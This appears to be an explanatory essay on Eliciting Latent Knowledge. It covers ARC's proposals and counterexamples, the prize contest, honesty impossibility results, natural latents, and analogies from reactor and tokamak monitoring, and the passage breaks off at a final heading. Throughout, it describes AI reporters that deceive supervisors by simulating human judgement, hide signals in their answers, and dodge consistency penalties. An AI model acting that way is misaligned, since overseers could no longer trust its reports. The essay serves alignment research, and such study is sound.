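The following numbers are invented. Suppose people recognise 10 kinds of object, each made of n cells in the predictor's model. Storing each kind's pattern takes one bit per cell, so the direct translator needs 10n bits. The human simulator needs 2,000 bits for the basic rules and another 100√n for the details of how the objects behave.

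| Cells in each object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 bits | 2,500 bits | Direct translator |
| 400 | 4,000 bits | 4,000 bits | Tie |
| 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 12,000 bits | Human simulator |

A heavier penalty would not help, because it multiplies both figures by the same amount. The builder could train a separate reporter for each kind of object, so that each direct translator needed only n bits. The human simulator would still need its whole model to answer questions about one kind of object. The two penalties would then be equal at about 13,700 cells instead of 400, but beyond that the penalty would again favor the human simulator.

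### Penalising computation

The builder can instead penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. The same problem arises if the predictor has, say, 10^13 nodes and the direct translator must read a large share of them. But the direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while the human simulator has to infer the most likely explanation from the video, which can be extremely slow. The direct translator's advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger.

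The penalty helps only if the training questions require such slow reasoning. If people can answer all of them by fairly quick reasoning, the human simulator needs a roughly fixed amount of computation while the amount needed for translation rises. Even questions that require slow reasoning might not separate the two reporters, since a question about the contents of an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues still considered this approach much more promising than the earlier proposals, because somebody might find questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy to answer from the predictor's results.

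Another version penalises the reporter for relying on late steps of the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later tears. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. A human simulator must wait until the predictor has also worked out that the screen tears, because people will discover the theft only if they see the tear. The penalty covers both the reporter's own computation and the predictor's computation up to the last result the reporter uses, so the reporter can't reduce it by reading the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's computation itself.

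The breaker changes the order of events so that a very skilled robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, it is clear that people will keep believing the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter could therefore stop as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This reporter finishes earlier than the direct translator, and the penalty will favour it if the shortcut ever saves time in training.

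### Penalising reporters that fit too many predictors

The builder gives a reporter a larger penalty the more predictors it would work with. This is meant to favour a direct translator, which depends on how a particular predictor works. Such a translator might find out whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would produce nonsense with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator, however, would work with any predictor that represented the footage, actions and forecast video in the same way.

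A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to. It stores a description of the right predictor and makes a few spot checks. If they match the description, it answers as a human simulator would, and otherwise it answers nonsense. Storing the description makes the reporter more complex, but perhaps not by much. The three rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines and can govern a grid of any size, so a predictor can be short to describe and still require a long dictionary. Christiano and colleagues did not consider the matter completely settled, because a predictor of the real world also has to describe the world's starting conditions, including people and their psychology, and that description can't be short.

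### Penalising inconsistent answers

The last of these proposals compares answers about many different plans. A human simulator can give a believable answer about each plan and still produce a strange pattern overall.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's data, and it gives such plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the robber. The diamond therefore looks safe in about 50% of the forecasts. People notice the memory access but see nothing significant in it, and they give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each.

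When the human simulator sees a safe-looking diamond, it assigns equal probability to the two explanations. Across all the plans, it reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in about 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. The builder can penalise the human simulator for reporting both too rarely, without knowing how the memory attack works.

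A bad reporter could start from the human simulator's answers, look for patterns that would make people suspicious, and alter some of the answers to remove them. This would require finding where people's expectations differ from the predictor's, which might mean running the whole predictor many times. But a model of intermediate size might reveal the same differences with much less computation. If the predictor is 10^12 times as large as people's own model, a model only twice the size of theirs might be enough to find some of their mistakes, and running it repeatedly would take very little computation compared with direct translation. Christiano and colleagues described this counterexample as far from conclusive and thought that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

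### What the authors would try

The approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in a room now to be there a minute later. A direct translator's answers would follow this pattern because the predictor strongly links the diamond's position at one time to its position at the next. A human simulator's answers would follow it because the simulator looks for explanations that fit human expectations. If researchers could trace these reasons automatically, they could favour reporters whose consistency came from the predictor. A bad reporter would have difficulty faking this, since the adjustments it made to appear consistent would themselves show up as the reason. But Christiano and colleagues admitted that the idea was vague and that they had no good definition of a reason.

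They also hoped to combine the penalties on computation and inconsistency with imitative generalisation, though they gave this less than a 50% chance of working. Even when the penalties failed to produce an honest reporter, they might force a bad one to contain a direct translator, as the reporter that stopped early did. People could then try to learn the translator separately and discard the shortcuts.

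If a powerful AI arrived without warning, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" would still use many of the methods that failed in its game of proposals and counterexamples. It would train a variety of reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. It argues that a reporter that fails on new cases will most likely do so by reassuring people, so a single alarm deserves attention. This rule protects the owner only if at least one reporter notices the tampering, and it would be useless if a reporter were trained to raise alarms whether or not there was any.

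### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose methods for training an honest reporter that survived all the counterexamples published so far. A proposal that required a new counterexample would earn at least $5,000, and the most promising new ideas could earn $50,000. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal received the top prize. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, although several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it.

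The largest group of winners trained the reporter to be useful to another AI. *ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, proposes making the predictor itself rely on the reporter's answers to forecast the video. A human simulator would pass on less of the predictor's information, so the forecasts should be worse. The weakness is that answers can carry hidden information. A reporter might phrase "the diamond is safe" one way to signal tampering and another way to signal that all is well, and the other AI could learn the code. Another entrant, in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, called hidden information the biggest flaw in a proposal of this kind.

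Limiting the answers to yes or no keeps the reporter from choosing its phrasing, and the builder can also check the answers against one another. But the reporter could still hide information in details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The builder can leave out questions about the Moon, but when tampering is possible, people are also unsure about much of what is happening in the room, and the reporter could hide information in those details too.

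Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a robber makes ten attempts, raising a screen in front of the camera twice as fast each time, until on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. What happens to the diamond is much the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator gives similar answers about both, while a human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. To penalise this switch, the builder must know which situations are similar, and the predictor's activations may not show this. If the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" would change the activations only slightly but greatly change the meaning.

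Other entrants wanted to start with a weak predictor, for which honest translation is easy, and update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improved. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that requires only small changes. The breaker replies that a predictor may at some point acquire an entirely new way of modelling the world. Even if the predictor made little use of the new method at first, the reporter would have to learn to translate it from scratch. It would be easier for the reporter to keep translating the old method honestly and simulate human judgement for the new one. Supervisors who had watched the reporter answer correctly for years might not notice the switch.

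Some proposals were to train the reporter on judgements from increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to a perfect judge. It might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with the quality of its judge helps, but the reporter may respond unpredictably when asked for a perfect judge's answer, because nothing in training resembles that request. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this idea to language models, training them on several levels of oversight and then asking for answers that would suit an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection applies here too, because the training data contain no judgements from such an evaluator.

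Simulated worlds would solve the labelling problem, because their designer knows where the diamond is even when the simulated camera has been fooled. ARC doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. A reporter trained in them might translate honestly in the simulations but switch to simulating human judgement in the real world. An AI could learn to generate more realistic simulations, but researchers would then need an honest report of what that AI knew about the world it had generated.

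### The forecast and what followed

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano himself gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would substantially change how they saw the problem.

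ARC changed direction within the year. In November 2022 it published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposed checking whether the diamond appears on screen for the normal reason. By 2024, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the original report. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent update by one of its researchers, describes the 2022 idea as "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on using a network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, to estimate how it behaves without relying on test runs. One aim is to estimate how often a system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing.

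The new direction came on time, but it neither solved the problem nor settled why the problem is hard. Another ARC researcher described 2025 as the fastest year for theoretical progress since 2022, although the recent advances mostly concern the estimation problems and do not yet provide an honest reporter. When ARC announced the contest, it doubted that better data alone could solve the problem and encouraged entrants to look inside the model. More than four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) supported this doubt by proving that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct.

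## What has been proved about honest answers and shared concepts

Friedl and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers receive the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. No instrument measures sunshine, but sunshine affects the reported measurements, so the AI may be able to work out whether the sun was shining. The developers want its best guess even though they cannot check it.

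A causal influence diagram describes this situation as a Bayes net with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, here the sunshine and the measurements. A decision node stands for the AI's answer, and a utility node for its reward in training. Arrows run into the decision node from everything the AI can see when it answers, and into the utility node from everything that affects the reward. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they never observe.

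A node is observable for the person making a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846.

Giving people more data does not always help. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone with a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and outputs a set of points. A person receives both feeds live, so they have the same data as the drone, but they cannot interpret the points. Neither directly observes the real sizes and shapes of objects, but the drone may guess them much better, so the person would still have to ask it how far away a wall is.

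### Truthful answers and honest ones

An answer is truthful if it matches the fact. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI's own model considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes),

where the probabilities come from the AI's model. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call.

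The first referee lacks information and the second has a bad model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an AI's observations settle the answer and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof needs some technical conditions, such as that the answers affect only the reward. Developers cannot see an AI's beliefs and reward answers that match them, so this result gives them a reason to reward true answers.

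This definition requires only a best guess. An AI that is 51% sure the diamond is safe and one that is 99% sure would both count as honest if they answered "safe", though a supervisor deciding whether to approve a plan would want to know how sure the AI is.

### Two agents with the same score

Friedl and colleagues also consider what happens when the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the AI's reward depends on the real weather, as measured at another station, a capable AI that learns of the jam will stop relying on the gauge. Suppose instead that the developers check answers against the gauge itself. The wind blows on 70 days out of 100, the other measurements give no clue to it, and only the AI finds out about the jam. (The numbers are invented.)

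An honest agent now answers "windy" every day, because that is its best guess. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, so it answers "no wind". The human simulator in the SmartVault example is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

| Answers out of 100 | Gauge works | Gauge is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent: developers mark as right | 100 | 0 |
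| Honest agent: really right | 100 | 70 |
| Evaluation simulator: developers mark as right | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluation simulator: really right | 100 | 30 |

If the gauge works throughout training, the developers see perfect scores for both agents. Checking the scores again after the gauge jams would make things worse, because the misleading agent would still have a perfect score and the honest one would appear to have failed.

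The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that developers reward the answer they consider most probable, that they are right throughout training, and that they would be wrong in at least one situation outside training. It also assumes that the training method is indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

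The proof compares two goals: giving the true answer and giving the answer the evaluator believes. As long as the evaluator is right, both goals lead to the same answers, so an agent that gives the answer the evaluator believes gets full marks. An indifferent method may therefore produce an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes, even in the situation where that answer is false.

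Friedl and colleagues prove a worse result for cases where developers make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Under the same technical conditions as before, every agent with the highest possible reward is then an evaluation simulator. Mistakes that follow no pattern don't necessarily have this effect, because the AI can do no better than give its best guess.

The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. It does not show that dishonest agents are likely, and it would still hold if a method produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000. The proof depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, from which the conclusion follows quickly. A developer could reject that assumption given good evidence that training favours honest agents, perhaps because they are simpler, but identical scores cannot provide it.

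The theorem also does not cover methods that inspect the system's internals. If developers could see that the AI represents the gauge as jammed but still answers "no wind", they could tell the two agents apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but they do not prove that this would work.

### Answering for a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes that developers might make honest answers more likely by telling the model who is judging it. In one of the paper's two experiments, a small language model has to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. A label gives the judge's "suggestibility" as a percentage.

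The judge gives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong sum. The reward for approving a wrong sum ranges from 0.5, when the label is 33%, to 1.5, when the label is 100%. The rewards for approving average 1, so a model that cannot see the label earns as much by approving every wrong sum as by correcting every one. A model that uses the label earns most by correcting wrong sums labelled below about 67% and approving those labelled above that.

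After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value the model had never seen. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without labels and 48.4% for models trained with randomly shuffled labels. But the model learned to follow the label in only six of the nine training runs. In the other three, it kept approving wrong sums.

The other experiment trained a model on political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, each with a matching label, and then asked it for articles that would suit an unbiased judge. The model treated opposing positions even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. It scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels offset part of the drop caused by the slanted articles.

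Neither experiment avoids the impossibility theorem. In the addition task, truthful answers already received a higher reward for every correct sum and for about half of the wrong ones, so the model only had to apply at 0% what it had learned between 33% and 67%. The model did not need to know anything its judges could not check, so the test cannot distinguish a model that answers for an ideal judge from one that answers for the most careful judge it has met.

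The theorem doesn't apply to the three failed runs, because it covers models that earn every reward they can, and those models missed some. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* itself raises a more relevant objection, that a model may treat the labels as names for the real judges and ignore a description of a judge that doesn't exist. The method could still make honesty more likely without contradicting the theorem.

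### When a concept can be translated

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so their theorem does not cover ontology mismatch. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observers who make the same predictions but may explain them with entirely different concepts. They ask when one observer can be sure that one of their own concepts is a function of the other's.

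Let S be one of the supervisor's concepts, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and let A be whatever the AI uses to explain the same data. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two groups of sensors. H(S | X₁) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, that remains when you know X₁.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models | The supervisor and the AI expect the same readings |
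| Mediation | P(X₁, X₂ \| A) = P(X₁ \| A) × P(X₂ \| A), and likewise for S | Once the concept's value is known, one group's readings give no further information about the other's |
| Redundancy | H(S \| X₁) = 0 and H(S \| X₂) = 0 | Either group alone settles S |

A concept that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no further information about a distant one.

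Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, the supervisor can be sure that S is a function of A if and only if S also satisfies redundancy, meaning that each group alone determines S. Redundancy is sufficient because, by mediation, A contains everything the two groups have in common, which includes S if each group alone determines it. Redundancy is necessary because the AI might use either group's raw readings as its variable, and S is sure to be a function of that variable only if each group alone determines S.

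The result allows for sensor errors. If A meets mediation exactly, the uncertainty it leaves about S is at most H(S | X₁) + H(S | X₂). Suppose the diamond is as likely to be in the vault as not, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. One group of sensors weighs the pedestal and the other watches it. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Sensors in each group | Uncertainty after reading one group | Most that A can leave |
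|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |

With one sensor in each group, the guarantee is too weak to be much use. With five, the best guess from the AI's variable would be wrong at most about 4% of the time, regardless of the variable's internal structure. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that observers must do the hard work of matching words to the right concepts.

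The example fails if someone can feed a false picture to the cameras and a false weight to the scales, because the errors are then no longer independent and neither group determines whether the diamond is there. Each group still determines whether the sensors show a diamond, so the guarantee now covers that concept instead. A supervisor could restore the original guarantee with two groups that no available action could corrupt, but would then have little need of the AI's report. In *natural latents*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader made the wider point that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

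### How well the guarantee survives noise

Exact natural latents are rare. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers two observers who each see one binary digit. If the digits are always equal, the observers share one bit of information, which each can determine from their own digit. If a random digit replaces one of them 1% of the time, the observations still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other, but there is no longer any informative fact that each observer can determine with certainty from their own digit.

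Its sequel, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how much one view can leave unsettled about a shared concept when the quantities involved follow a bell curve. It uses the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room. If a concept explains everything the two views have in common, one view can leave almost half a bit of it unsettled even when the views are nearly identical. This is because a second view of similar quality halves the variance of an estimate, which adds half a bit of information however good the first view was.

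This drawback matters more for fine measurements than for yes-or-no questions. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The second batch always adds to what the first shows about the exact bias. But knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or tails. So supervisors may do better to ask whether the diamond is in the vault than exactly where it is.

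The agreement condition has a more serious weakness. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a chance of about one in 2^50. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because that much evidence would convert either observer to the other's view. Yet the first observer's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second's is empty.

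One reader replied that sensible observers would keep the two theories of the channel separate and weigh them as rival hypotheses. Another doubted that an AI's training data and a person's experience differ in this way. These replies make the example look less typical, but a supervisor who knows only that the AI's predictions are close to their own still has no general guarantee.

### Whether world models converge on human concepts

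Some researchers expect AI systems to learn concepts that people recognise, even if nobody designs them to. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the useful ways of summarising the world depend much more on the world than on who is summarising it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that different AIs should therefore arrive at similar concepts, and that being able to read a world model would solve ELK. It adds that the parts of an AI that plan and act must all use the same world model, which should push the model towards a consistent format.

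Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the words could refer to. Natural latents might explain this. They are the smallest summaries that account for what two parts of the world have in common, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use them.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* concedes that the evidence is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its descriptions of the tower fit the new location, but its answers to questions about Rome did not mention the tower. This suggests that the model did not store its facts about Rome in one place.

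Direct tests mostly compare AI systems with each other. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this on models that predict the results of actions in five simulated environments, including mazes, a rope and an object to push. The models used different vision networks to process images. Those using transformers, the more recent design, generally grew more alike in which situations they treated as similar. Models using a ResNet, an older design, showed no clear convergence towards the others.

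Some of the reported convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and that deeper ones do too because researchers pick the best match from more pairs of layers. When they corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores for randomly mismatched inputs, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still represented the same inputs as close neighbours, but not at the same distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies can reach conflicting findings because they use different criteria for alignment.

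Similarity may also depend on the stage of the computation. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that the similarity between language models' representations was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards, where 1 is a perfect match. This drop may matter less for a reporter, which needs the model's picture of the situation, than for someone trying to explain the model's choices. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same thing. Ice cream sales rise and fall with the number of people swimming, but a record of sales is not a record of swimmers. Two AIs could also have similar representations while both used concepts that no person has.

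Designers could try to build human vocabulary into the system instead of waiting for it to emerge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that names observed and latent variables in the same natural language and has to state the latent facts it relies on. Training penalises the predictor for assigning inconsistent probabilities to those statements, so giving a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion should lower its reward. According to the paper, the safety guarantees do not require a full solution to ELK. However, the paper's argument about hidden knowledge applies only to what the model can put into words, and there may be no words for the messy parts of a world model that worried Christiano and colleagues.

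## Two control rooms: a stuck valve and a fusion plasma

Engineers often need to know about parts of a machine that nobody can see. They usually take measurements and use a theory of the machine to calculate the rest, without asking the controller. The result therefore doesn't depend on the controller's honesty, and it is in human terms because people wrote the theory. But the method can fail if the instruments measure the wrong thing, if too many of them give false readings, or if the theory doesn't fit the situation.

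### A light that reported a command

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at about full power when a pump that supplied cooling water stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. Rising pressure in the cooling system opened a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Steam and water escaped. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

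A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the light did not show this when the valve stuck again.

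The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the staff shut a backup valve. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 120,000 litres of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity. The operators could have limited the damage by leaving the emergency pumps on. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade body, explains that their instruments suggested too much water was already going in. The operators therefore did not replace the lost coolant, and the core overheated.

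| | Valve closes | Valve sticks open |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sent to the valve | Close | Close |
| Panel light | Power off | Power off |
| Position switch on the valve, had there been one | Closed | Open |
| Coolant | Stays in | Escapes |

The light correctly showed that a command had been sent, but it misled the operators because they thought it showed the valve's position. The command and the position matched whenever the valve worked, so years of correct readings would not have shown the operators which of the two the light indicated. A log of an AI's commands has the same limitation, and so does an AI that answers "the valve is closed" only because it has sent the signal to close it. A position switch would have reported where the valve actually was, although a switch can also break.

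The commission added that the operators did not heed other signs of the leak. For example, the valve emptied into a tank in the basement, so a rising level in the tank would have been evidence that the valve was open, whatever the light showed.

### Calculating a leak

State estimation turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. It works out a machine's hidden state from its measurements and a model of how the state changes. Suppose a tank holds L litres of water and loses r litres a minute through a valve that nobody can see. The model has two rules:

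L one minute later = L − r

r one minute later = r

One gauge reading gives the level L but not r. If the gauge shows 1,000 litres and then 970 a minute later, the tank is losing 30 litres a minute, so the valve must be open. This calculation does not use the signal sent to the valve.

In control theory, a system is observable if its measurements over time determine its whole state. (Friedl and colleagues use the word differently, for facts that a decision-maker sees directly.) *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives the standard test for linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. Two matrices describe such a system: A contains the rules for change, and C shows what the sensors measure. For the tank,

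A = [1 −1; 0 1] and C = [1 0],

where the semicolon separates rows. The test stacks C on top of CA, then CA², and so on, and asks whether the stack has as many independent rows as the state has unknowns. Here C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, −1), which are independent, so two readings determine both unknowns. If the only sensor were a flow meter on the leak, C and CA would both be (0, 1). People could then watch the meter for a year without learning how much water was in the tank.

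Real readings contain errors. Suppose the gauge shows 1,000, 960 and 950 litres at one-minute intervals. No constant leak fits these exactly, so the estimator finds the starting level and leak rate with the smallest total squared error. The best fit is a start of 995 litres and a leak of 25 litres a minute. It predicts 995, 970 and 945 litres, which differ from the readings by 5, 10 and 5 litres. If the differences had been several hundred litres, the operator would have known that something was wrong with the gauge or the model.

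Small errors do not prove the model is right, though. If a forgotten pump adds 20 litres a minute, the valve is really losing 45, but the readings and the fit stay the same.

The operators at Three Mile Island made a mistake of this kind. No instrument showed the level of coolant in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This was reliable in normal operation, but when the pressurizer leaked at the top, it could look full while the core was losing water. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the information from the plant's other instruments as inadequate or misleading.

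### Voltages for 19 coils

The second control room belongs to TCV, a fusion experiment in Lausanne, Switzerland. TCV is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that a neural network had controlled the plasma by commanding all 19 of TCV's control coils.

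Ten thousand times a second, the policy receives the magnetic flux through 34 loops of wire, the magnetic field at 38 points and the current in each of the 19 coils. It also receives the target current and shape for the plasma. Each time, it has 50 millionths of a second to turn these numbers into a voltage for each coil, for a total of 190,000 voltages a second.

The policy learned this by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator calculates the plasma's shape, which no sensor on the real machine measures, so training could reward the policy for matching the target shape. Degrave and colleagues then ran the trained policy on TCV without further adjustment.

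An observer would learn little from the voltages. A voltage changes the current in a coil gradually, and changing currents in the other coils, the metal vessel and the plasma affect that current too. The plasma responds to the combined field. Degrave and colleagues also note that different voltages can produce the same plasma shape.

Some of the controller's voltages are unrelated to the plasma's shape. TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. After the designers penalised currents near zero, the policy learned to command more voltage at those moments. An observer might have mistaken the extra voltage for an attempt to move the plasma.

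In another test, the designers specified only the plasma's position and current, but the policy also made the plasma rounder. This removed an instability that affects tall, narrow plasmas. The solution was sensible, but a supervisor would want to know about it and would have had to look at the plasma's shape to notice.

### Reconstructing the plasma

The hidden state here is the plasma's shape and position. Physicists find it with a program called LIUQE, which searches for the distribution of electric current in the plasma that best fits the magnetic measurements. As with the tank, the best fit is the one with the smallest squared errors. LIUQE considers only distributions that satisfy the Grad–Shafranov equation, under which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure. It then uses the current distribution to calculate the plasma's edge, which is the outermost magnetic surface that closes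 on itself.

Conventional controllers need this calculation while the plasma is running, but the learned policy does not, so Degrave and colleagues ran LIUQE afterwards to check how well the policy had controlled the plasma. LIUQE does not use the policy's activations, and its output is in terms physicists chose, such as the position of the plasma's edge in centimetres.

In the main test, the reconstructed edge was typically 0.75 cm from the target, well within the researchers' 2 cm goal. LIUQE's reconstructions typically match the edge visible in camera images to about 1 cm, so the real plasma may have been somewhat further from the target than 0.75 cm, but a large undetected error is unlikely. An experiment with two plasmas in the vessel at once has separate evidence from camera images, which show both.

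The check is separate from the policy but shares some of its possible sources of error. LIUQE uses magnetic measurements from the same machine and, like the training simulator, relies on the Grad–Shafranov equation. A badly calibrated probe could cause errors in both the policy and the check.

### Learned plasma control since 2022

By October 2026, learned policies had controlled the magnetic fields of at least four more tokamaks. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists DIII-D in the United States and EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China. Researchers have also used learning to avoid tearing instability on DIII-D (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*) and to plan safe shutdowns on TCV.

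On the EXL-50U tokamak, the policy has the narrower job of keeping the plasma at the right height. Failure can damage the machine. In one series of 251 runs, 38% ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, mostly because it had moved up or down out of control. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned policy take over in more than ten runs. It typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, about as well as the conventional controller.

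The DIII-D policy commands 18 coils 4,000 times a second without the live reconstruction that the conventional controller needs. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with more heating than the example used for training. The policy kept the centre of the plasma in place but let the outer edge drift much closer to the wall. A supervisor would have seen this drift in a reconstruction of the edge but not in the commands.

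In later work on the same machine, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) added a small output to the policy's last hidden layer. It uses weighted sums of the activations to give the positions of eight points on the plasma's edge, relative to their targets. It works like a probe, except that the researchers trained it together with the policy, so it also influenced what the activations came to represent. The simulator supplied the correct positions for training.

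On two real runs, the eight points were on average 1.21 cm and 1.43 cm from the edge calculated by EFIT, DIII-D's counterpart to LIUQE. This is good evidence that the policy's activations contain the plasma's shape in an easily readable form. But the score uses the distance from each point to the nearest part of the edge, so a point can be in the wrong place along the edge and still score well.

That matters for the second run, in which the X-point, where the magnetic surface at the plasma's edge crosses itself, was 6.9 cm from its target, compared with 2.8 cm in a simulation of the same task. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings may have had a constant error that EFIT's calibration corrects. If so, the readout from the policy lacked that correction.

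Engineers at TCV have also tried giving the network less direct control. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026), a network proposes a current for each shaping coil, and conventional controllers work out the voltages and enforce the machine's limits. LIUQE gives the network live estimates of conditions inside the plasma. A supervisor could in principle put the proposed currents into the Grad–Shafranov equation and calculate the plasma shape they should produce, though the currents themselves still don't describe the plasma. Calculating the shape from voltages is much harder because their effects build up over time.

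### A controller that corrects a false reading

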